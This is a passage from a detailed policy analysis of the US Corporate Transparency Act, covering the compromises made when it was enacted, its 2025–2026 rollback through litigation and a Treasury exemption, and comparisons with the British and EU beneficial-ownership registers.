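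- The person owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the company.
- The person exercised "substantial control" over it, a phrase the act did not define.

The second test caught cases the first missed. If five partners each owned 20 percent of a restaurant, nobody would reach 25 percent, but the restaurant would still have to report the partner who ran it. Nominees did not count as owners, so the invented Harbor Lane LLC would have had to name Reed, its real owner, even if a lawyer's name was on the papers.

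The company had to give a name, a date of birth, an address and the number of a passport, driver's license or similar document for each owner and for whoever filed the papers to create it. New companies had to report when they formed, and existing ones within two years of the Treasury's rules taking effect.

Earlier versions of the bill required companies to file every year. The final act required an update only when reported information changed, and gave companies up to a year to send it. FACT Coalition's *A Brief Summary of The Corporate Transparency Act* (2020) said that only a change in ownership would require an update, but the act covered a change to any of the reported information, including an owner's address.

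Someone who lied to the register or failed to report could face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, a criminal fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. Anyone who leaked from the register faced a longer maximum sentence of five years, or ten in the worst cases.

The penalties for not reporting applied only to willful violations, which the act defined as intentional violations of "a known legal duty," so an owner who didn't know about the reporting form could not have broken the law willfully. James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, overlooked this in a December 2024 speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Unanimous Consent Request--H.R. 5119* (2024), when he warned that small business owners could go to jail over a form that most of them didn't know existed.

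### What the sponsors gave up

Some of the compromises in the act date from the 2020 conference, and others are much older. They weakened the law either by making the register less useful to investigators or by leaving fewer people with a reason to defend it.

| Compromise | Objection it answered | What it mainly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying number for investors | Repeated updates | Almost nothing |
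| Court approval for state and local police | Searches without a judge | Usefulness |
| No explicit duty to check entries | Burden on companies | Usefulness |
| Exemptions for larger and regulated firms | Duplicate reporting | Both |
| Register closed to the public | Owners' privacy | Defenders |
| Rewriting of the banks' rule | Firms naming their owners twice | Defenders |

The identifying number was the best compromise. It spared investors the repeated updates, and investigators lost no information because FinCEN could look up the person behind the number.

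Court approval was a more serious compromise because it burdened local police, who have the fewest resources for tracing owners by other means. The burden was limited, though, because a magistrate or even a clerk of courts could give the approval, according to the negotiators' joint statement, reprinted in Tax Notes' *Excerpts Available of Defense Authorization Act Summary*. A county detective investigating Reed would have needed one approval instead of three rounds of legal process.

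The detective's department would also have needed a secure system for storing the data, trained users, a permanent log of its requests and a yearly audit. For a small sheriff's office, those rules might have been a bigger obstacle than the clerk. The concession won over McHenry but hardly anyone else, and the small-business lobby still objected. In its letter of December 8, the NFIB complained that federal and foreign police could still get owners' details without a subpoena or warrant.

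It is less clear that the lack of checking came from a compromise. The act required the Treasury to ensure that the information was "accurate, complete, and highly useful," but it did not require anyone to compare a company's report with another record. McHenry did not list this among the changes he had won, though the act's repeated instructions to minimize the burden on companies also discouraged checking. Banks could have done some of the checking by comparing the register with what customers told them, but they could see a customer's entry only with the customer's consent.

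Opponents exploited this weakness. Lankford repeated Pat Toomey's objection that criminals would lie on the form. Michel (2020) had made a similar argument for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *Senators Trying to Add Beneficial Ownership Requirements* that July, citing experts who considered Britain's register "riddled with inaccuracies."

The exemptions addressed a fair complaint about duplicate reporting, since many of the exempt firms already reported to regulators. But firms with more than 20 full-time employees and over $5 million in sales were exempt whether or not their owners' names were on file elsewhere, and so were most subsidiaries of exempt companies. Suppose Reed also owned a paving business with 30 workers and $8 million in sales. If the paving business bought Harbor Lane, neither company would have had to report Reed.

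This loophole probably mattered less than the grievance it created. The NFIB pointed out in its letter that the duty fell "only on America's smallest businesses," those least able to handle paperwork, and Lankford was still making that point four years later. The big firms that might have defended the law had no stake in it. But if the law had covered them, they might have fought it, and the Chamber of Commerce might never have endorsed it. Exempting them was probably worth these drawbacks in 2020.

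The last clause in the list of exemptions let the Treasury add more, and in 2025 the department used it to exempt American companies. The clause looks like an ordinary provision for cases the drafters hadn't thought of, and McHenry didn't claim credit for it, but it weakened the law more than anything he had demanded.

Because the register was closed to the public, the law lost its most vocal potential defenders. Public access had never been a serious prospect, since even Carl Levin's 2009 bill would have released names only under subpoena. In 2020 McHenry added further safeguards, which he compared to those for tax returns. Agency heads would have to certify twice a year that their procedures complied, and congressional auditors would review the system every year.

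Journalists could not search the register, so they had no stories about what it had revealed. Companies that wanted to know who was behind a counterfeiter could not search it either, although their trade groups had lobbied for the law. When the Treasury stopped collecting Americans' names, journalists and these companies lost nothing they had been using.

Because the register was secret, only the government could provide evidence that it worked. McHenry had also complained in 2020 that FinCEN offered him "anecdotes of very scary stories" instead of data, and the act required the bureau's director to testify to Congress every year for five years. The requirement was reasonable, but it made the law's reputation depend on an agency that answers to the president. In 2025 FinCEN still held the evidence when it wrote the exemption.

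The act ordered the Treasury to rescind all but the first paragraph of the banks' rule, while keeping the basic duty to identify and verify customers' owners. Both sides had wanted the rule rewritten, but the timing of the change caused damage. The community bankers' association, ICBA, claimed credit for the relief in *'Beneficial owner' reform included in defense bill set for final vote* (2020), and Blaine Luetkemeyer told the House that it would end the practice of making banks do the government's job.

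But the Treasury had until a year after the reporting rules took effect to do this, and it missed that deadline. If Congress had started both changes on the same day, banks would have had savings to protect by 2025, and small firms would have had one duty to complain about instead of two.

### Did it have to be the defense bill?

Supporters and opponents agreed on why the act ended up in the defense bill. Michel wrote that the transparency bills had repeatedly stalled, and predicted that if senators couldn't get the measure into the defense bill, they would try the next must-pass bill. Smith said the defense bill was the only conference report the House would vote on that session, and perhaps the only one in two years. The act almost certainly could not have passed in December 2020 without the defense bill.

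It is less clear whether the act could have passed alone, because the Senate never voted on it separately. The House had approved it as a separate bill. Four Republicans on the Banking Committee had sponsored the Senate bill, Crapo was negotiating in good faith, and the FACT Coalition counted both Trump and President-elect Biden as supporters. But most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a bill about company records would have had to compete with the pandemic for time. Supporters would probably have needed to attach it to a must-pass bill, though the next year's might have worked as well.

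The conference gave McHenry more power than he would have had in an ordinary vote. He had organized against the act in 2019 and lost, but the 2020 deal seems to have required his agreement, even though Democrats controlled the House. In exchange, he publicly supported the law, telling the House that the conference had produced "a better product." His support remained conditional, and in April 2021 he and Luetkemeyer wrote to the new Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, to press for confidentiality, according to Flook (2021), in *House Republicans Ask FinCEN to Protect Sensitive Data Amid Beneficial Ownership Reforms*.

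The defense bill also left little room for debate. The House voted five days after the final text appeared. *Pending Defense Bill To Require Reporting Of Beneficial Ownership* (2020), a summary by the law firm Stinson, described the ownership provisions as "buried" in more than 4,500 pages. The House allotted one hour to debate the whole bill. Four speakers brought up shell companies, all in support of the ownership provisions, and Maloney had one minute.

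Maloney, the House member who had worked longest on the law, then voted against the defense bill that enacted it, because she objected to the size of the Pentagon's budget and to a program that gives military equipment to local police. Many Republicans who had rejected the act in 2019 voted for the bill. The vote of 335 to 78 is therefore a poor measure of how many members wanted a register.

Four years later, Lankford told the Senate that the measure had been "stuck" in a defense bill and that almost nobody had noticed. Sheldon Whitehouse, who had sponsored his own ownership bill, replied that two Senate committees had worked on it. Both were partly right. Senate committees had held hearings on the subject for years, though none had approved a bill. Members of Congress who followed financial crime knew the arguments well, but most owners of small firms did not. Lankford said that 80 percent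 of small businesses in New York and 72 percent in Rhode Island, Whitehouse's state, had not yet filed.

The act itself made this worse. It relied on state filing offices to notify companies of the new duty, but gave the offices until two years after the rules took effect to start. The Treasury's rules gave most existing companies only one year to report, so a state could send its first notices a year after the companies' deadline and still comply with the act.

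By then the House had voted 420 to 1 to delay the requirement for a year. Some of the 420 probably supported the law and only wanted to give owners more time to hear about it, but almost nobody was willing to defend the existing deadline. The delay failed in the Senate that day because Lankford had asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Whitehouse objected.

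## How the United States undid its law, 2021 to 2026

Sheldon Whitehouse's objection in the Senate kept the filing deadline at January 1, 2025, but a federal judge in Texas blocked the requirement the same month. The Treasury issued its exemption in March. The act is still law, and the first appeals court to rule on it found it constitutional.

### Four ways to undo a law

A rollback narrows or ends an enacted law's requirements. The four ways to do this differ in how many people must agree and how easily a later government can reverse the result.

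| Route | Who has to agree | What reverses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeal | Both houses of Congress and the president | A new law |
| Rule | The agency that carries out the law, if the law gives it the power | A new rule, or a judge |
| Court order | One judge, until a higher court steps in | An appeal |
| Non-enforcement | The head of the agency | An announcement |

Opponents of the Corporate Transparency Act tried all four methods. Non-enforcement is the quickest, but it gives companies little security because the legal duty remains and the next Treasury secretary could start enforcing it. That is probably why the Treasury issued a rule within weeks of its non-enforcement announcement on March 2, 2025.

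### The filing duty comes and goes

Opponents first won in court in March 2024, two months after companies began reporting. The National Small Business Association, a lobby group separate from the NFIB, had sued in Alabama. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, and the government defended the law mainly under Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states. According to Leddy's *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*, the judge held that Congress had overstepped by regulating the "non-commercial act of incorporation." The order protected only the plaintiffs, so everyone else still had to file.

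The judge in the Texas case blocked the act nationwide in early December 2024, less than a month before the deadline for existing companies. The plaintiffs included a corporation called Texas Top Cop Shop, a livestock company, the Libertarian Party of Mississippi and the NFIB. The dates below come from their later request to the Supreme Court, Texas Top Cop Shop's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment*, and from Morrison Foerster.

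| Date | Event | Did American companies have to file? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early December 2024 | Texas judge blocks the act nationwide | No |
| December 23 | Appeals judges suspend the order | Yes |
| December 26 | Other judges of the same court restore it | No |
| January 23, 2025 | Supreme Court suspends it again | No, because another Texas judge had issued a similar order |
| February 18 | The other judge suspends that order | Yes |
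| March 2 | Treasury says it won't enforce the act against Americans | On paper only |
| Late March | Interim rule exempts American companies | No |

The January 1 deadline had no effect because the first Texas order was in force at the time. Owners had to follow the appeals to find out whether they had to file a form with the government. Bill Belknap, who chairs the National Small Business Association, complained of "massive confusion", though his own group's lawsuit was one of the causes.

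The delay probably mattered more than the judges' reasoning. Both Texas orders were on hold by February, but they had carried the deadline past January 20, when President Trump returned to office. If existing companies had been required to file by January 1, most of the work would have been finished under an administration that wanted the register, and Bessent would have had less of a burden to remove. Even so, FinCEN later counted about 15 million reports filed by American companies before the interim rule, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a post by a writer on offshore finance (Pycraft, 2026). FinCEN had expected about 32 million companies to report.

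### Is owning a company an activity?

On December 16, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, reversed the Alabama ruling.

The opponents' case rested largely on a 2012 Supreme Court decision in a lawsuit the NFIB had brought against President Obama's health insurance law. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to regulate commerce presupposes existing commercial activity, so Congress could not use it to make people buy insurance. The Texas plaintiffs argued that the CTA had the same defect, because it applied to companies merely for existing. A company that filed its formation papers but never traded might still owe the government a report.

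The Eleventh Circuit's judges disagreed (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). The judges reasoned that Congress had regulated how companies do business after they form, particularly how secretly, and not the act of forming one. They wrote that the law "effectively prohibits anonymous corporate dealings." The law also exempted inactive businesses, and the plaintiffs hadn't identified any covered company that did no business.

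The plaintiffs had attacked the act as a whole, which lawyers call a facial challenge. To defeat it, the government only had to show that Congress could reasonably believe anonymous companies, taken together, had a large effect on interstate commerce. The judges therefore didn't have to decide the hardest cases, such as an LLC that only holds a family's cabin. Its owner could still argue that the act is unconstitutional as applied to that company.

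The opponents also relied on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. They argued that demanding private information from millions of people to look for crime is a search without suspicion. They could cite a 2015 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Los Angeles ordinance letting police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand. The government could cite a 1974 decision that upheld a rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions, now those over $10,000. The Eleventh Circuit found the CTA closer to the bank rule, because every covered company had to supply the same few facts and no officer chose whom to ask. The distinction is a good one, but it may not satisfy people who object to the government having the list at all.

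The ruling upheld the act but had little practical effect, because the Treasury had stopped applying the act to nearly everyone nine months earlier. The judges also repeated Congress's finding that owners' names help to fight financial crime, while the Treasury's official position was that the names of American owners would not be "highly useful."

### Why opponents kept suing

The National Small Business Association asked the Supreme Court to take its case in April 2026. The Texas plaintiffs also asked the Court to hear theirs, before their appeals court had decided it. According to the Supreme Court docket for *National Small Business United v. Bessent* (2026), West Virginia and 24 other states supported the association, as did groups representing gun owners and homeowners' associations.

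The states were still fighting a law that no longer applied because they wanted a ruling that no later Treasury secretary could reverse. In a brief quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*, they said the full act "could spring back to life" under another administration.

The government obtained three extensions of the deadline for its reply and answered on August 21, a week after the final rule took effect. It asked the Court to turn the case away because the association might no longer have a live complaint, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*. The association replied that only a ruling could stop a future administration from applying the act to American companies again (Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*). On October 5, the first day of its new term,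 the Court declined to hear either case (MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*).

The Court did not rule on whether the act is constitutional, so the Eleventh Circuit's ruling stands in that court's region. The exemption helped to protect the act from its opponents, because if the Treasury had enforced the law, the justices would have had a much stronger reason to hear the case and might have struck the act down.

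### The power to exempt

The Treasury made its 2025 exemption through an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. FinCEN had planned to issue the final rule by the end of 2025, but told a court that a lapse in its funding and other factors had caused delays. The interim rule stayed in force for almost 17 months. The final rule kept the interim rule's exemptions and added small ones. For instance, a foreign company no longer had to name an American who had filed its registration papers.

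Both rules relied on the act's last exemption, which lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies whose reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to the authorities. Bessent applied it to every company formed in the United States. That left only about 20,000 foreign companies covered, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz.

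As the law firm Fennemore points out, the earlier lawsuits were about whether Congress could pass the act, and the dispute is now about whether FinCEN can remove the act's main requirement. Twenty states and the District of Columbia argue in their lawsuit of October 27, 2026, that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the act, and they want the court to cancel both rules.

The Treasury's best argument is the wording of the clause, which puts no limit on the size of a class. Congress guarded against misuse by requiring two other cabinet members to agree, and Bessent made the required findings and got their signatures.

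The states can point to the rest of the act, which covers both American and foreign companies. The exemption removes the American ones. If Congress had wanted a register of only foreign companies, it would hardly have included American companies in the act or listed 23 narrower exemptions, which now make almost no difference.

The Treasury's finding about usefulness is also open to question, because it depends on whether the test applies to the typical company in the class or to the class as a whole. A bakery's report is probably useless to the police, but a report from Harbor Lane LLC, the invented company that the official Reed used to hide a house, would be very useful. State files don't distinguish the two, so the Treasury can't exempt the bakery as an American small business without also exempting Harbor Lane. Bessent described the class by its typical member, the law-abiding owner,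 although Congress had passed the act to find the exceptions.

The states seem to have the better argument, because it would be odd for Congress to let the Treasury secretary cancel most of the law through a power to make exceptions. Since 2024 federal judges have also had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. But they may still decide that Congress deliberately left this choice to the secretary. If the states win, the original rule would normally take effect again, and tens of millions of companies might have to file reports again.

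### The Treasury's reasons and the replies

The Treasury's main reason was still the burden on honest owners. FinCEN had earlier estimated that burden at nearly $30 billion in the first two years, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*.

The department also argued that nobody had shown the reports to be worth that much. FinCEN acknowledged in the interim rule that its earlier estimates of their value were "partially speculative". But the act requires a finding that the reports would not be highly useful, and uncertainty about their usefulness is not such a finding. The obvious way to find out was to keep the register running and count the cases it helped to solve. Hardy and colleagues suggested that FinCEN might yet do that analysis and use it to justify a broader rule years later.

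FinCEN's third argument was that banks still ask corporate customers who owns them, which it called an important safeguard. But an investigator has to find the right bank first, and FinCEN had also loosened the bank rule. According to Morrison Foerster, since February 13, 2026, a bank has had to identify a company's owners only when the company first becomes a customer, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier answer, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

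*Corporate Transparency* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined what remained and found that most states require regular reports from companies. But those reports may list only managers, officers or directors, who need not be the owners. The paper also noted that the Treasury's own 2026 assessment of money-laundering risks described criminals using shell companies to hide the proceeds of drug trafficking, fraud and cybercrime. In May 2026 the auditors recommended that the Treasury work out how to address the gap and give Congress and the police useful information about it. The Treasury disagreed, although the act requires it to tell Congress when criminals significantly abuse exempt companies.

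### Deleting the names

On the day it issued the final rule, FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Bisanz and colleagues explain that FinCEN plans to sweep the database once, removing everything about American companies and about any individual it reasonably believes to be a U.S. person, based on documents such as passports and driver's licenses. It will not delete information from filings made after February 10, 2027.

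If FinCEN deletes everything it holds on American companies, it would presumably also delete the records of their foreign owners. A Delaware company that had truthfully reported a Russian owner would disappear from the register. That would be hard to reconcile with the Treasury's argument that foreign owners are the danger.

The case for deletion is about privacy. Many people who commented on the interim rule asked for it, and FinCEN agreed that "privacy, information security, and the trust of the public" favored removing data it would no longer collect. A database of home addresses and identity documents is a risk to the people in it, and without updates it becomes less useful every year. An official who believed the exemption was lawful and permanent would have good reason to delete the data.

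But the exemption may not be permanent, since a new secretary could withdraw it with another rule. Deleting the 15 million reports would be the hardest step to reverse, because a later government would have to ask the companies to file again. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) complains that FinCEN announced the deletion without warning or public comment. The states also argue that deletion would break federal record-keeping rules (Sidley).

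Federal agencies generally can't destroy records unless the National Archives agrees. FinCEN has asked for permission, and the Archives took comments until November 30, 2026. Pycraft had found no public decision by December 1. FinCEN could have sealed the data until the lawsuit ended, which would have addressed much of the privacy concern and kept the states' case from becoming pointless.

### Repeal, and a copy in New York

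H.R. 425, the Repealing Big Brother Overreach Act, would repeal the law outright. Its sponsor is Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican. It had 191 cosponsors, all Republicans, when the House Financial Services Committee scheduled a session to consider it in the spring of 2026. It has not become law. Counting Davidson, its supporters were 26 short of a majority in a full House, and the bill would also have faced the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

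The exemption probably reduced the pressure on Congress to repeal the law. Owners who no longer had to file had little reason to press their representatives, and members of Congress could tell them the problem had gone away. The opponents who still cared about repeal were mainly the organizations that went to the Supreme Court, which feared the next administration.

States could have filled the gap, and New York tried. In December 2023, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law requiring LLCs to report their owners to a public state database, which an amendment closed to the public the following March. The law adopted the federal definitions, including any later federal regulations, so when the Treasury exempted American companies in 2025, it also exempted them from New York's law.

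New York's legislature passed a bill to separate the state's law from the federal one, but Governor Hochul vetoed it on December 19, 2025. Hardy and colleagues report that she objected to imposing a duty on New York businesses that federal law did not. The state law that took effect on January 1, 2026 covers only LLCs formed outside the United States. Adam Kaufmann, the Manhattan prosecutor, told the U.S. Senate in 2009 that a state acting alone would lose business to the others, and Hochul's veto fits that prediction.

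### The Task Force's verdict

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) inspected the United States in March 2026, a year after the interim rule. Its report, published on December 1, assessed how effective American measures were and how well American law matched FATF standards (FATF 2026).

The United States did well overall on effectiveness, with nine of eleven areas rated high or substantial, one more than in 2016. Its efforts to keep criminals from misusing companies were again rated low. The other low rating was for supervision outside finance, where lawyers, accountants and real estate agents still have no comprehensive duties to guard against money laundering.

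The effect of the rollback is clearer in the rating of the law itself, which the Task Force lowered to partially compliant two years after raising it to largely compliant in *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). According to the passages Pycraft quotes, the assessors said the United States had not shown that such a narrow register was proportionate to the risks. They accepted that investigators could trace owners in complex cases, but found that scattered records and slow access kept investigators from looking for suspicious companies systematically.

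The assessors asked the United States to "remove the exemption for reporting on US persons" within three years. They also placed it under enhanced follow-up, which requires more intensive reporting on its progress but is separate from the Task Force's "grey list" of countries with serious failings. Being on that list can make foreign banks wary of a country's customers. On November 6, before the report came out, the Treasury announced that the Task Force recognized the American system as effective, which was true of most of it.

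The rating is unlikely to restore the register by itself. Congress ignored similar findings in 2006 and was slow to act on those of 2016. But the rating does give the states and campaigners a judgment that the Treasury's reasoning on risk was inadequate, from outside assessors with no stake in the American argument over small business.

### Why so few people defended it

The majorities that overrode the president's veto had formed to pass a defense bill rather than the ownership register inside it. By March 2025, three of the people who had negotiated the ownership measure, Carolyn Maloney, Sherrod Brown and Patrick McHenry, had also left Congress.

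The Treasury's slowness made things worse. The act gave the department one year, until January 1, 2022, to write the main rule, but FinCEN published it nine months late. Companies began reporting three years after the act became law, and most existing ones had another year to file. If the Treasury had moved faster, it could have collected the names by 2023, given the police two years to use them, and shown the law's opponents a list of solved cases.

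According to GAO, FinCEN had completed only the first of five stages of giving agencies access to the register, a pilot with six federal agencies. Banks and the local police whose organizations had lobbied for the law were still waiting for access. When the final rule came out, Nelson Bunn of the National District Attorneys Association called the register an "indispensable tool". It may have become one, but few of his members had probably used it in a case.

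The owners who had to file were the people who dealt with the law directly. Those who filed had spent time on it or paid somebody to do it, and if they benefited, for example from fewer frauds, they would not notice. Those who had not filed had no reason to regret it, and the NFIB and the National Small Business Association spoke for them.

The banks had even less to defend after February 2026, when FinCEN stopped requiring them to reconfirm a company's owners every time the company opened another account.

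Police groups, anti-corruption campaigners and a few conservative security experts objected, but they could only file comments, not block a regulation, and FinCEN adopted the exemptions anyway. State attorneys general had more power because they have staff lawyers, can sue without raising money and can argue that the deletion harms their own investigations. They sued 19 months after the interim rule, perhaps because they were waiting for a final one. State filing offices had been among the first to fight a federal ownership law in 2009, but by the end of 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states offered the best chance of restoring one.

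## Public registers in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union began making companies report their beneficial owners years before the United States did. For years nobody checked the information companies gave Britain's register, and in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that had opened registers to everyone. But neither Britain nor the EU has exempted its own companies from reporting, so they can be used to test which parts of the American experience mattered.

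### A promise at the G8

Britain chaired the G8, a group of large economies, in 2013. According to the UK government's *G8 2013* (2013), published just before the June summit, companies would have to find out who owned and controlled them. Companies House, the agency that registers British companies, would keep this information in a central registry for police and tax officials.

Campaigners wanted the register to be public. On June 19, 2013, an opposition member of Parliament asked the prime minister, David Cameron, why he was hesitating. According to Hansard (2013), the record of parliamentary debates, Cameron replied that there were strong arguments for a public register, but that announcing one would give up leverage over countries Britain hoped to persuade. He also wanted to win the support of responsible businesses. Global Witness (2013) reported that Britain and the United States had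 committed to registers, France, Italy and Canada would probably only consult on the idea, and Germany, Japan and Russia had rejected it.

The American promise went unfulfilled for years because President Obama needed Congress to pass a law and no committee would approve one. Cameron's coalition had a majority in the House of Commons, where government bills rarely fail. In October 2013, after a consultation, Cameron announced that the register would be public. In the UK government's *Public register to boost company transparency*, he said people needed to know who legally owned companies and "who really benefits financially from their existence." A press release from his office, which appears in Tax Research UK's *Cameron announces the UK will have a public registry*, presented the plan as a move against tax evasion, "backed by business leaders and charities."

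The timing came from the summit rather than a scandal. The Panama Papers came out almost three years later, in 2016, the year the register opened. A summit can force a decision much as a disaster can, but ministers know when it is coming and can prepare an announcement for it.

The British definition of an owner is close to the American one. The register lists "people with significant control". According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), these people may hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove its directors, or influence its key decisions in some other way. British companies have applied such a definition for a decade, though American opponents fought for years over whether one was workable.

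### Entries that nobody checked

Anyone could read the register, but the registrar had little power to question what companies put in it. Opponents in Washington used the resulting errors as an argument against copying Britain.

The scale of the problem became clearer after the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House power to demand answers and remove entries. By the end of March 2026, according to Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026), it had removed 95,200 addresses of owners, 119,000 addresses of directors and other officers, and 151,000 registered offices. It had also edited 77,900 formation documents because they contained personal data without consent. These figures cover only bad addresses and documents, and nobody knows how many companies named the wrong owner.

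Some of the abuse was large-scale. Investigators found that three connected firms had helped to register more than 11,000 British companies, mainly for clients in China, without making any of the required customer checks. Thousands of the companies had no real presence in Britain, and many shared one address where mail piled up. The High Court shut the three firms down.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

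Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 comes closer to being a trigger for reform than any event in the American story. Parliament rushed through a law on foreign companies that own British land, and its Register of Overseas Entities opened on August 1, less than six months after the invasion. In *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, Matthew McGlynn of RUSI, a London defense institute, calls the invasion the catalyst for reforms that were "long-overdue". This supports Thomas Birkland's argument that events speed up changes people already want. Russia's annexation of Crimea eight years earlier had led to no such law in Washington.

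The new register covers the kind of arrangement that the American one now misses. If Reed, the invented official who hid a house behind three companies, had bought a house in London, Harbor Lane LLC would have had to report its beneficial owner as an overseas company. Until it did, it could not easily have sold, leased or mortgaged the house. That restriction probably works better than the fines. By March 2026 Companies House had issued 445 penalties, worth £23 million, for failing to register, and had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. The register is weaker on trusts, because the public sees only the trustee's name. Companies House had approved eight of 27 applications to see more.

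The 2023 act also introduced identity checks. Since November 18, 2025, new directors and owners have had to prove who they are, and existing ones were given a year to do the same. Each person does this once, online or through an authorized agent, then uses a personal code to link their verified identity to every company they own or run.

Identity checks started slowly. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official figures showing that only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of owners had confirmed their identity by the end of June 2026. By November 11, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026), 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements tied to their yearly filing, and another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement. *Identity verification is making the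 UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Enforcement has been mild so far. *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (Insolvency Service, 2026) announced the agency's first convictions, with fines of £80 to £307, plus costs.

An identity check establishes that a person is who they claim to be, not that they own the company. If Reed paid a lawyer to pose as Harbor Lane's owner, the lawyer could easily pass. The checks should do more to stop fraudsters from using invented people and stolen names, which they can otherwise do by the hundred. Some of the agents who carry out the checks may also be dishonest, and Companies House lists complicit agents among the common forms of abuse. The agency has postponed the next wave of checks to finish checking directors and owners and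 to deal with feedback, according to Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*.

The British rollout also avoided a mistake that hurt the American law. Weeks before that law took effect, most small business owners hadn't heard of its requirements. British companies must now give Companies House an email address, and the agency sent 30 million emails in about a year. In a survey of 1,016 senior decision makers in early 2026, 77 percent were at least somewhat aware of the changes to company law. The figure was 40.5 percent in a survey the year before, though the question was worded differently. The Institute of Directors, a business group, welcomed the checks as protection for honest directors, while in the United States the NFIB was still fighting a much simpler form.

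### The EU opens its registers

The EU legislates on this subject partly through directives, which each member state must write into its own law. Zigo (2023), in *CJEU*, an article in the *Bratislava Law Review*, traces how two directives changed access to ownership data. The fourth anti-money-laundering directive, adopted in 2015, made every country keep a central register of beneficial owners. Authorities, banks and anyone who showed a "legitimate interest" could consult it, but the directive didn't define that phrase. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* found that investigative journalists and campaign groups often could not get access, or could not use the data effectively when they did.

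The fifth directive, adopted in 2018, opened the registers to everyone. *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), in which the Court of Justice of the EU struck down this public access, quotes the lawmakers' reasons. They expected scrutiny by the press and civil society to help investigations, and thought owners would behave better if anyone dealing with a company could learn their names. Countries could charge a fee, require readers to register online, and hide the details of owners who faced exceptional risks such as kidnapping or blackmail.

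The EU adopted the duty to report eleven months before the Panama Papers appeared, so the leak can't explain that duty. It may help to explain why the EU opened its registers to the public two years after the leak. Some results came quickly. Transparency International EU's *Public access to beneficial ownership registers in the European Union* (2026) describes how campaigners used Slovakia's open register in 2018 to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a big agricultural company.

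### Why the court closed them

Two cases from Luxembourg reached the Court of Justice. In the first, a real estate company asked the national register to hide the details of its owner, whom the court called WM. His job often took him to unstable countries with high crime, and he feared that publicity would put him and his family at risk of kidnapping or extortion. In the second, a company called Sovim made the same request, arguing that publishing its owner's details breached the right to privacy whether or not anyone was in danger. The register refused both requests, and a Luxembourg court asked the Court of Justice whether the rule was valid.

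In January 2022 the court's adviser, Advocate General Pitruzzella, thought the interference with privacy was only moderate because the published facts were limited and not very sensitive. The main change Pitruzzella proposed was to stop countries from publishing more than the directive's basic list.

The judges went further on November 22, 2022. The Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20* (2022), explains their reasoning, and Zigo and eucrim's *No unrestricted access to data of beneficial owners* give more detail.

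1. Publishing owners' names affects their private lives, even though the information concerns business.
2. The effect is serious. Anybody can find out about a person's wealth and investments, for reasons unrelated to crime, and can keep and spread the information.
3. Fighting money laundering is important enough to justify even a serious interference, and public access does help.
4. But the EU had gone beyond what was strictly necessary. The earlier system, with its test of legitimate interest, intruded much less, and the benefits of opening the registers to everyone did not make up for the difference. If "legitimate interest" was hard to define, that was no reason to abandon it.
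5. Optional safeguards, such as online registration and exemptions in exceptional cases, did not protect owners enough.

The fourth step in the judges' reasoning is the weakest, because they compared public access with a system that had worked badly. If journalists could not use the older registers, opening them to the public may have helped more than the judges recognised. But lawmakers could have fixed the older system by defining "legitimate interest", as they later did.

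Transparency International EU also objects to the second step. It argues that registers show neither an owner's net worth nor a company's assets, that owners can usually give a work address, and that nobody has produced evidence of harm. The last point is less persuasive, since a blackmail victim may never learn where the blackmailer found the name, and a stranger can read a company's accounts alongside its register entry. But the group had some support from the court's adviser, who had called the interference moderate.

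John Devitt of Transparency International Ireland called the European Court of Justice's ruling on company ownership the biggest setback in 30 years for the fight against corruption, organized crime and tax evasion (*ECJ ruling on company ownership branded a 'setback' in fight against crime*, The Irish Times, 2022). *Transparency but not at any cost*, a note published at the time by the law firm Macfarlanes, lists Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Luxembourg and the Netherlands as having already restricted access to their registers. At least eight countries shut out the public, including reporters and campaigners, although the judges had said that both groups had a legitimate interest in access. Fourteen formally stayed open, though some charged fees, required identity checks or limited downloads to one company at a time.

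The court has since extended its reasoning. A Latvian law put the details of every shareholder in certain companies online, including email addresses and identity document numbers, for anyone to download in bulk. Seventeen small shareholders challenged it. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), issued that September, held that EU law forbids such unconditional access, even when the aim is to enforce sanctions.

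### Legitimate interest, second attempt

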